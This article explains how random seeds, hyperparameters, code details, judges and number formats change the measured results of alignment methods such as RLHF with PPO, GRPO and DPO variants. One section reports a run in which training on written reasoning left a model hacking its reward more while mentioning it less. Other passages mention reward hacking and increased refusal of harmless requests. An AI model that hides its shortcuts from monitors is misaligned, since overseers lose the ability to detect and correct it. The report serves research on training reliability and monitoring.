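# How much alignment results depend on seeds, hyperparameters and implementation details

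## Why two runs of the same method can give different results

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. For language models, much of that work happens in training, and researchers regularly propose new training methods. A typical paper compares a model trained with the new method to one trained with an established method, using the same test questions, and reports that the new method scores a few points higher. Often each score comes from a single training run.

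Training depends on chance and on many small choices that papers leave out. If a researcher repeats a run and changes only the random seed, the score can move by several points. A method's advantage of a few points may therefore disappear when the run is repeated.

### How developers align a language model

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model continues the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then drifts through Florida politics, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. A model that has gone through the later stages of training gives the name, adds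 his dates in office and stops.

The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO is a long-established algorithm for this step. A newer one, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

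A reward model only approximates human judgement. If training optimizes too hard against it, the reward score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The usual protection is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. Whoever runs the training has to choose the strength of this penalty. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes it as a guard against reward hacking and degenerate language. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop.

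Developers now chain several of these methods together, so the final score depends on the random choices and settings of every stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a pipeline of SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final stage called charter alignment. Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 7.3 points, and DPO raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, by 33.5. The alignment stages also made the models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

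### Where the variation comes from

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of new weights, the order of the training examples and the answers the model samples while it learns. A run is one complete training of one configuration with one seed. *GzDRL* (2026) shows the seed's effect with ten runs of PPO on a hovering task in a robot simulator. Five runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Training variance is the spread of scores across runs that differ only in the seed. Scores also fluctuate between the last few saved checkpoints of a single run, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats that fluctuation separately, partly because training large models repeatedly costs too much.

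Concern about seeds predates aligned chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with identical settings apart from the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Hyperparameters and codebases also affected their results. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson's group reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

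Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the KL penalty. They can distort a comparison in much the same way as a lucky seed, even though they are not random. The tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher tries for a method before reporting its best result. If a researcher tries fifty configurations of a new method and only one of a competing method, the new method will probably look better even when the two are equally good, because the best of fifty noisy scores is usually higher than a single score.

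Implementation details are choices in the code that a method's description leaves open, and they affect testing as well as training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, examined a benchmark on which models call outside software over several turns of conversation. Passing the earlier turns in the model's own chat format, instead of pasting them into one message, raised scores by about 6 to 8%. Changing the test's seed changed scores by up to about 3%. For one small model, adding a few sentences to the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) helped at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

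Because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions, or items, even a finished model would score somewhat differently on another equally good set. This variation is called item sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With a fresh set of 100 questions, either count would typically shift by about five, so the gap of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

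Decoding noise is the variation in one fixed model's answers to the same prompt, which arises because models usually pick their words partly at random. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model family, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, but on a test with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Even small decoding noise can matter when comparing models. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, decoding noise usually exceeds the error from which questions the test happens to include, and that averaging over repeated answers makes the comparison much more precise.

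Another language model often grades open-ended answers, and the choice of judge adds variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments and found that different judges favour different systems when they score answers one at a time on a scale. Asking the judge to choose between two answers removed nearly all of that disagreement, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That difference is larger than the median improvement in the 53 published comparisons that Anand recovered.

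Hardware arithmetic is the least visible source of variation. Computers round after each addition, so the total of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds them. That order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts they handle at once. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12 hardware configurations with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so should give the same output every time. For one reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on the AIME'24 mathematics competition and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set of problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation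 fell to zero on AIME'24 and nearly to zero on MATH500.

### Why more test questions do not remove the effect of the seed

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to write out their reasoning in Greek. After weeks of comparing training corpora, they retrained one configuration of a Qwen model, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

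The three runs have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single run from the mean, of 4.4 points. The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if somebody repeated all the runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For these runs it is wide, from about 63 to 85, because three scores give only a rough idea of the spread. The standard deviation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two good runs and one bad one may also reflect an occasional training failure more than even scatter.

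An arm is one of the configurations that a study compares. The uncertainty of its mean score follows approximately from this formula, in which variance is the square of the standard deviation:

variance of the arm's mean ≈ (seed variance ÷ number of seeds) + (item variance ÷ number of items) + residual

The residual covers decoding noise and chance variation in how a particular run does on a particular question. Adding questions shrinks the item term and most of the residual, but not the seed term, because the new questions still test the same trained model.

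Kirouane and Petrocheilos put item sampling error at ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question test. If that is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the standard error is about 1.7 points, well below the 4.4 points for the seed. With these two values and the residual set to zero, the formula gives the following standard errors for an arm's mean.

| Training runs | Test questions | Standard error (points) |
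|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.5 |

A hundredfold increase in questions buys almost nothing while there is only one run. Once there are ten runs, more questions become worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to judges. In Anand's formula, the variance from judges that favour particular systems shrinks only with the number of judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives an example from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts. Differences between prompts are the largest source of variance in a single score, but averaging over all 80 reduces their effect. With only one judge, its leniency or severity then accounts for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark result. Hyperparameters and implementation details need separate treatment, because more seeds cannot average out a choice that affects every run. A badly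 chosen learning rate, for example, lowers the scores of all runs in an arm.

A comparison between two arms is noisier than a single result, because both arms vary with the seed. If each arm has one run and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. The largest single-run recipe effect in the Greek study was 6.3 points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. The authors calculated that a reliable test would have needed about 11 seeds per arm. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, more than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

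In all three runs, the typical reasoning trace was entirely Greek, and its median length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The consistency in language is less impressive than it looks, because a score already at its maximum has little room to vary. Formatting was less stable. The share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, and the run with the highest share was also the least accurate.

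One accuracy effect did survive replication. Across 15 separately trained arms, those trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, against 66.7 for those with a second phase of ordinary conversation data (p = 0.0008). The arms also differed in their corpora, and a test that accounted for this gave much weaker evidence (p = 0.125, with very few valid rearrangements of the data). The result is more reliable than any gap between single runs, but a replication with corpora balanced across the two groups would still be useful.

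Training variance can be smaller than this. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs of its method, which is within the 0.2 to 0.8 points caused by decoding noise on one of its mathematics tests. Researchers have to measure the spread for each method and outcome, and three runs give only a rough estimate.

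### Claims about a method and claims about a model

How much repetition a result needs, and of what kind, depends on the claim. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a model "artifact", one particular set of trained weights, from the "procedure" that produced it. If a company wants to know whether the model it is about to release refuses dangerous requests, its question is about an artifact. Retraining would not answer that question, because users will use only the released model. The company needs enough test items, repeated answers where decoding is random, and some check on the judge that scores the answers.

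Repeated decoding on the same questions does not measure item sampling error, which is the variation in scores that comes from which questions a test includes. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran one vision-language model on the same tests under three seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points. The paper states that it does not use those figures to decide whether two models differ, because the questions were the same in every run.

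A claim that a training method makes models safer or less biased is about a procedure, so replicating it means repeating the training run. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, with different seeds and measured gender bias in how systems built on them linked pronouns to occupations. Accuracy was nearly constant, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the bias measure, a correlation with real employment statistics, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one copy might have found hardly any bias or a great deal. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a safety measure is stable too. The Greek experiment showed almost the reverse pattern, in which accuracy varied and the language of reasoning stayed the same.

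The 25 copies also allowed a test of a remedy, further training on text with swapped pronouns. This lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), a convincing result because each treated model could be compared with an untreated one that had the same seed. Training from scratch on the altered text seemed to lower the correlation by another 0.06. The evidence for this extra reduction looked strong when the analysis allowed only for the choice of seeds (p = 0.005) and borderline when it allowed only for the choice of test examples (p = 0.053), but it was weak when the analysis included both sources of error (p = 0.132).

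Readers often lack the information to check this. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation was run more than once.

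## The same reinforcement learning algorithm in different codebases

Testing the effect of the code takes longer than testing the effect of the seed, because somebody has to write the code again instead of changing one number and retraining. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reimplemented an influential RLHF experiment from 2020, in which OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran SFT, reward model training and PPO with four seeds for each size. They used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately.

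The rebuilt pipeline reproduced OpenAI's main finding that larger models write summaries that are preferred over human-written ones more often. The paper lists 25 implementation details behind this result. Huang and colleagues had to infer some of them from OpenAI's code and released models.

### What the PPO formulas leave open

PPO adjusts the model to increase a reward with two parts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

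Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second term is the KL penalty, where π is the model being trained. Huang and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.05, so a KL of 20 lowers the reward by one point.

PPO uses each batch of answers for several updates and limits how far those updates can go. For each token it maximizes:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

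The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. A is the advantage, which is positive when the result is better than a separate value model predicted from the text so far. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token with positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as it was when the answer was generated.

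The choice of padding token can affect whether a model learns to stop writing. Answers in a training batch differ in length, so the code fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens and ignores those tokens when it computes the loss. If the end-of-text token is used as padding, as is common, the code also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the trained model often continues past the end of its summary. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate padding token.

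The end-of-text token also matters for the reward. A reward model outputs a score at every token, but training makes only the final score meaningful. In one example from the paper, most of the earlier scores lie between −7 and −2, and the final one is 0.65. Code that reads the score at the wrong position trains the language model on a meaningless number.

An answer that never reaches an end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's code had probably given such answers a fixed score of −1, and they did the same. This teaches the model to finish within the length limit, but −1 is a penalty only compared with the scores of good summaries. In another of the paper's examples, the 6.9B reward model gave a finished summary from an SFT model a lower score, −3.4.

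Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two passes over the same text give different probabilities. The ratio ρ should be exactly 1 before the first update, because the model has not changed yet, but dropout moves it away from 1 and makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages. They also started the value model from the weights of the reward model, which gives PPO better updates early in training.

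Reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, lowered the win rate in an ablation. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, GPT-3.5, generally preferred longer ones. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening performed about equally well, so whitening had affected the win rate by shortening the summaries. Length does not fully explain the win rates, since the PPO models beat the SFT models at every summary length.

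### Two failed runs out of four

The best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries. At 1B, two of the four PPO runs ended with a KL of around 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of their output had no spaces between words. The training objective did not reveal the problem. With a β of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, but both runs still had a higher total reward than the other 1B runs.

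This is over-optimization, and the failed runs differed from the healthy ones only in their seed. A researcher who trained a single 1B model would have had an even chance of concluding that the method does not work at that size. Reward model accuracy would not have revealed the failures, because it varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across the four 1B seeds. Agreement with the judge, GPT-3.5, was a more useful sign. The 1B reward models agreed with it on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. The smallest models were therefore optimizing a score that conflicted with the judge from the start, which probably made the failures more likely.

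### What GRPO means in different frameworks

GRPO removes the value model and some of the details above, but it adds new choices. Most researchers now run it through a framework, a software package that supplies the whole training loop. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced the code history of seven open-source frameworks and found that they include many modifications of GRPO as optional settings. Of the methods that reached a framework, 29% changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss, compared with 9% of those that did not. Two runs labelled GRPO can therefore differ in several small settings that a paper may not mention.

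In the original version, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and each answer gets the following advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then maximizes an average over answers, in which |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i:

(1/G) × Σ_i (1/|y_i|) × Σ_t min(ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

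The original also subtracts a KL penalty. Two popular modifications change the averaging. Token-level aggregation replaces both divisions with a single division by the total number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes two answers, a correct one of 100 tokens with reward 1 and a wrong one of 400 tokens with reward 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the original advantages are +1 and −1. The averaging rule then determines each token's weight.

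| Averaging rule | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Long answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 1/200 | 1/800 | 50% |
| Token-level aggregation | 1/500 | 1/500 | 80% |
| Dr. GRPO with a constant of 1,000 tokens per answer | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 80% |

Under the original rule, training discourages each token of the wrong answer only a quarter as strongly as it encourages each token of the correct one. Doubling the wrong answer to 800 tokens would halve the discouragement per token. Wrong answers can therefore grow longer with little penalty, which researchers call length bias. Dr. GRPO gives every token the same weight regardless of answer length. With token-level aggregation, an 800-token wrong answer would raise the shared divisor from 500 to 900, which would also weaken the signal for the correct answer.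 The small absolute weights in the last row matter less than they seem, because the usual optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels a constant factor on the whole loss.

The original formula divides by the standard deviation, which puts extra weight on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. If four in eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

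Even a gradient labelled "standard" can leave out parts of GRPO. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a "standard GRPO gradient" that does not divide by length or standard deviation, and a footnote identifies it as the Dr. GRPO variant. The gradient also compares each answer with the average of the other answers in its group.

TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, three of the frameworks in Pan's study, offer overlapping options in different places and under different names. The table shows one example, clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit separately from the lower one. The last column gives the number of methods published since 2025 that each framework had added by autumn 2026.

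| Framework | How a user selects a variant | Name of the clip-higher setting | Recent methods added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | A field for the type of loss | epsilon_high | 24 |
| verl | Named advantage estimators and policy losses | clip_ratio_high | 30 |
| OpenRLHF | Command-line choices and switches | eps_clip_low_high | 9 |

Defaults matter more than options, because many users never change them. TRL made token-level aggregation its default in August 2025, so training runs described as "GRPO in TRL, default settings" used a different loss before that month than after it. TRL also sets the KL penalty to zero by default, so users who want the original algorithm's protection against drift must switch it on.

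A bug fix can have the same effect. In June 2025 a developer of NeMo-RL, NVIDIA's framework, wrote a correction to the way the KL penalty enters the updates, then withdrew it because tests showed no gain. A year later, a fix applied the correction to every run with a KL penalty. Repeating an old experiment of this kind with the new code gives different updates from the same configuration file, though the earlier tests suggest the difference may be small.

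Several such changes can have a large combined effect. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out that DAPO, the 2025 method that introduced clip-higher and token-level aggregation, was compared with a plain GRPO baseline that scored far lower and collapsed. A new method would look much better against that baseline than against GRPO with the modifications that frameworks now provide.

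### Answers that the code fails to score

Training code also has to handle answers whose scoring fails, for example because a program crashes or a grader times out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and testing AI agents. Verifiers, a library for reinforcement learning environments, turns an error in the reward function into a reward of zero. TRL's GRPO code marks a missing reward as "not a number" before it computes the group's advantages.

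How the code handles a grader crash affects every answer in the group. In a group of four, two answers might earn a reward of 1, one might earn 0 and one might crash the grader. If the code counts the crash as zero, the group's mean is 0.5, and training discourages the answer that crashed the grader as strongly as the wrong one, even if it was correct. If the code leaves the crash out, the mean is 0.67. Before any division by the standard deviation, each correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.33 instead of 0.5, and the wrong answer gets −0.67 instead of −0.5.

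Readers can rarely tell how often this happened. None of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed runs next to its main score. Of the audit's 51 entries (one repository counts twice), 31 drop failures without showing how many, and 11 include them in the score.

Evaluation code also varies. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one group's evaluation code and 48.8 with another's. The two versions used different prompt templates and extracted the answers differently. If two labs train with identical code but evaluate with different code, a gap this large could hide almost any effect of training or be mistaken for one.

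### When generation and training use different arithmetic

The formulas so far assume that the model in training generated the answers it learns from, which researchers call on-policy training. In practice, frameworks generate the answers with a fast inference engine and compute the updates with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token, but the probabilities differ slightly because the engines' calculations round differently. For example, the inference engine produces tokens one at a time, while the training engine processes a whole answer in parallel.

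The discrepancies accumulate over an answer, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the engines disagreed by about 1% on each token, independently and in random directions, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. If every error went in the same direction, the factor would be about 21,000. The problem can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, because a tiny rounding difference can change which parts are used.

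As a result, nominally on-policy training becomes off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. If the training engine gives an answer y probability π(y) and the inference engine gives it probability μ(y), then answers for which μ(y) is larger than π(y) appear too often in the training data, so the average update points in the wrong direction. Running more seeds would not remove this error, just as it would not fix a badly chosen learning rate.

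The standard remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each answer's update by the ratio π(y) ÷ μ(y), so that overrepresented answers count for less. The ratio can become extreme for long answers, so a few answers may dominate the update. Two common variants limit this with a threshold C. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above C with C, while masked importance sampling discards answers whose ratio exceeds C. If C is 2, an answer with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking.

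Qi and colleagues report that truncation applied to single tokens prolongs training but does not fully stabilize it, because the updates remain biased. Masking whole answers is more stable, but the model learns slowly. The usual implementations of both need an extra pass through the model, which adds about 25% to the compute needed for training. Both methods also leave what Qi and colleagues call a deployment gap, because training improves the model as the training engine computes it, while users get the model as the inference engine computes it.

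Qi and colleagues traced the mismatch mainly to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most training now uses. BF16 covers a very wide range of values but has only 7 bits for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format has 10 bits for precision, which makes that gap eight times smaller. FP16's narrow range can round very small gradients to zero, but standard software prevents this by scaling up the loss before computing the gradients, then scaling the gradients back down. Switching formats takes a few lines of code.

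With answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, FP16 brought the two engines' probabilities much closer together. Without further training, the format hardly affected test scores. With an 8,000-token limit on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 22.6 in BF16, 20.1 in FP16 and 22.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. In training, however, FP16 gave more stable runs, faster convergence and better final performance. Qi and colleagues found this with GRPO and several other algorithms, with different model families and in two frameworks, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

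FP16 has not made the corrections obsolete. In October 2026, six of Pan's seven frameworks offered truncation and six offered masking, and TRL turns truncation on by default when users generate answers with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The developers of Ring-1T, an open model with a trillion parameters, tried truncation but did not keep it, and their report is Pan's source for masking. Users also still run into the mismatch. Pan found 48 reports of training failures in the frameworks' public discussions, and 12 of them named the mismatch. Another 23 described a collapse without giving a cause, so the mismatch may account for more than 12.

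Comparisons of alignment methods should therefore hold the inference engine and number format constant. If a lab tests its new loss function in FP16 and compares the result with a competitor's score from a BF16 run, the difference may come from the number format rather than the loss.

### Five PPO libraries compared on video games

Video games allow a cleaner measurement of the codebase's effect because training takes little enough compute to repeat many times. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 56 Atari games using PPO from five popular libraries, with the same hyperparameters throughout and five runs for each combination of library and game. Half of all runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL scored better than a professional human tester, compared with fewer than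 15% of runs with RLlib and Tianshou.

The three better libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, agents trained with Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points, compared with 0.9 million for each of the other two libraries. Baselines scored higher because a default setting in a supporting package allowed longer episodes. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit for all three, the Baselines average fell to 0.85 million, and the significant differences disappeared in Atlantis and two other games. The libraries also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but removing those differences did not change the results.

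The differences in six games remained unexplained. With 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about three would show a difference by chance, so some of the weaker results may not be real. Chance can't explain the difference in Chopper Command, where agents scored 5,519 and 6,057 with two of the libraries but 914 with Baselines, even after the fix.

Hundal and colleagues then tested whether switching libraries could overturn a published conclusion. They repeated three experiments from an earlier study that had recommended settings for DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated running task. With a different library's version of DDPG, two of the three conclusions changed. For example, the largest network no longer beat a medium-sized one.

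These effects may differ in size for language models. A game-playing agent starts from random weights, whereas RLHF adjusts a model that already writes well and often penalizes large departures from it. But defaults can cause differences in both settings. With either an inherited default for episode length in Atari or TRL's changed default for loss aggregation, a researcher could match every hyperparameter listed in a paper and still train differently.

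### Training pressure on written reasoning

Which text the reward covers can also affect whether people can notice misbehaviour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. If the reward also covers the reasoning, a model can score better by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

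Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run that trained on the written reasoning and did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

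Google also examined a comparable run from after it hid the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. With only one run of each kind, another seed could change the exact percentages considerably. The direction of the change matters more for evaluating safety training. A researcher who tracked only how often the reasoning mentioned hacking would have recorded a large improvement, while the solutions themselves showed more signs of hacking.

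## DPO and its rivals when each gets the same tuning

DPO leaves less room for the coding differences that affect PPO and GRPO, because it normally trains on a fixed set of preference pairs instead of newly generated answers. Researchers have published many variants of DPO, usually reporting that the new one wins. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) criticize a common way of getting such results, which is to search a grid of settings for the new method and compare its best run with a baseline at default settings.

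### The DPO loss and four variants

A loss is the quantity that training reduces. For one pair of answers, DPO's loss is:

−log σ(β × (s_w − s_l)), where s = log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

The subscripts w and l mark the preferred and rejected answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score s is positive when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Training normally starts from the reference model, so both scores start at zero and the loss starts at 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

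The hyperparameter β controls how far the model has to move from the reference before the loss flattens out. When the gap reaches 10, the loss is 0.31 if β is 0.1 but still 0.64 if β is 0.01, so with the smaller β the model can reduce the loss a lot by moving further away. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so the two settings interact. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, plotted quality against the ratio of learning rate to β and found a similar pattern for each method in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. A researcher who tunes β or the learning rate but leaves the other at its default may miss a method's best result.

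The table shows how four rivals change the loss. In SimPO, a is the answer's average log-probability per token. In ORPO and ASFT, o is the logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the answer's probability adjusted for length.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | (s_w − s_l − 1/(2β))² | Aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one |
| SimPO | −log σ(β × (a_w − a_l) − γ) | Drops the reference model and asks for a margin γ |
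| ORPO | SFT loss − λ × log σ(o_w − o_l) | Drops the reference model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage |
| ASFT | SFT loss − λ × (log σ(o_w) + log σ(−o_l)) | Like ORPO, but scores each answer separately |

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because their preference terms depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. ASFT is pointwise, so it pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, whatever the gap between them. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the rejected answer scores −1, a DPO-style loss with β at 1 is 0.13, and it doesn't change if both scores rise by two. ASFT's preference loss rises from 0.63 to 1.36. A model can therefore lower a pointwise loss by shifting all its scores on a prompt, even when it already ranks the answers correctly.

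### Eight methods in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared these five methods and three more pointwise ones, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO. They first split ORPO and ASFT into two stages, like the others, with SFT followed by training on the preference term alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model, adjusted for length. Two-stage ORPO scored 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. Extra tuning can't explain ORPO's improvement, because they tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the original form and only three learning rates for the two-stage form. ORPO's small lead over DPO did not hold on ArenaHard, which also uses a language model as judge. DPO scored 17.5% there and ORPO 15.3%.

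ORPO and ASFT also lacked the scale factor β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. Tuning β added 3.46 points to ORPO and 8.27 to ASFT on AlpacaEval 2. On Reddit summaries with a 3B model, it added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 to ASFT's, which rose from below 50% to 87.2% at the best setting. A new method could have beaten the published version of ASFT by 40 points on this task just by including β and tuning it.

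For the main comparison, the team trained three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on the same conversations, then applied each method to the same preference pairs. The team planned to try at least six values of β with four learning rates, but in practice the amount of tuning differed. On the 8B model, it tried only one learning rate for SimPO, and it skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because their scores were already falling as the rate decreased. The table gives the number of settings, calculated from the published ranges, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores in per cent.

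| Method (8B model) | Type | Settings tried | Best score | Mean of the three best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

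The four pairwise methods score within 1.4 points of one another, and on average they score 5.1 points higher than the pointwise methods. This gap is more convincing because the pointwise methods scored lower despite having more tuning settings, 112 in total compared with 67 for the pairwise methods.

The gap depends on the model and the task. On the 3B model, all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4%. On the summaries, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, which left little room for differences. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use part of the model's capacity to shift whole sets of scores, and that this matters only when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. They tested the idea on a toy network with one to eight hidden units, using 1,000 random seeds per configuration. When they built a bias towards certain prompts into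 the data, the pairwise methods led most clearly at three hidden units, and the lead disappeared above four. Without the bias, the methods performed identically. This supports their explanation, although the toy network is far smaller than a language model.

### What the significance test and the error bars measure

The paper uses a permutation test on the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, and the p-value is the share of those divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. On the 8B model every pairwise method outscored every pointwise method, so only the real division qualifies and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest value the test can produce, and it would be the same whether the groups were half a point or fifty points apart.

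On the 8B model, the test gave a p-value of 0.014 for all four measures, but these results are not independent because they come from the same eight trained models. On the 3B model, the p-value was 0.014 for two measures and 0.057 and 0.443 for the others. The test also assumes that nobody chose the grouping after seeing the scores. The Mistral 7B results help check this assumption, because every pairwise method again outscored every pointwise one on all three measures reported.

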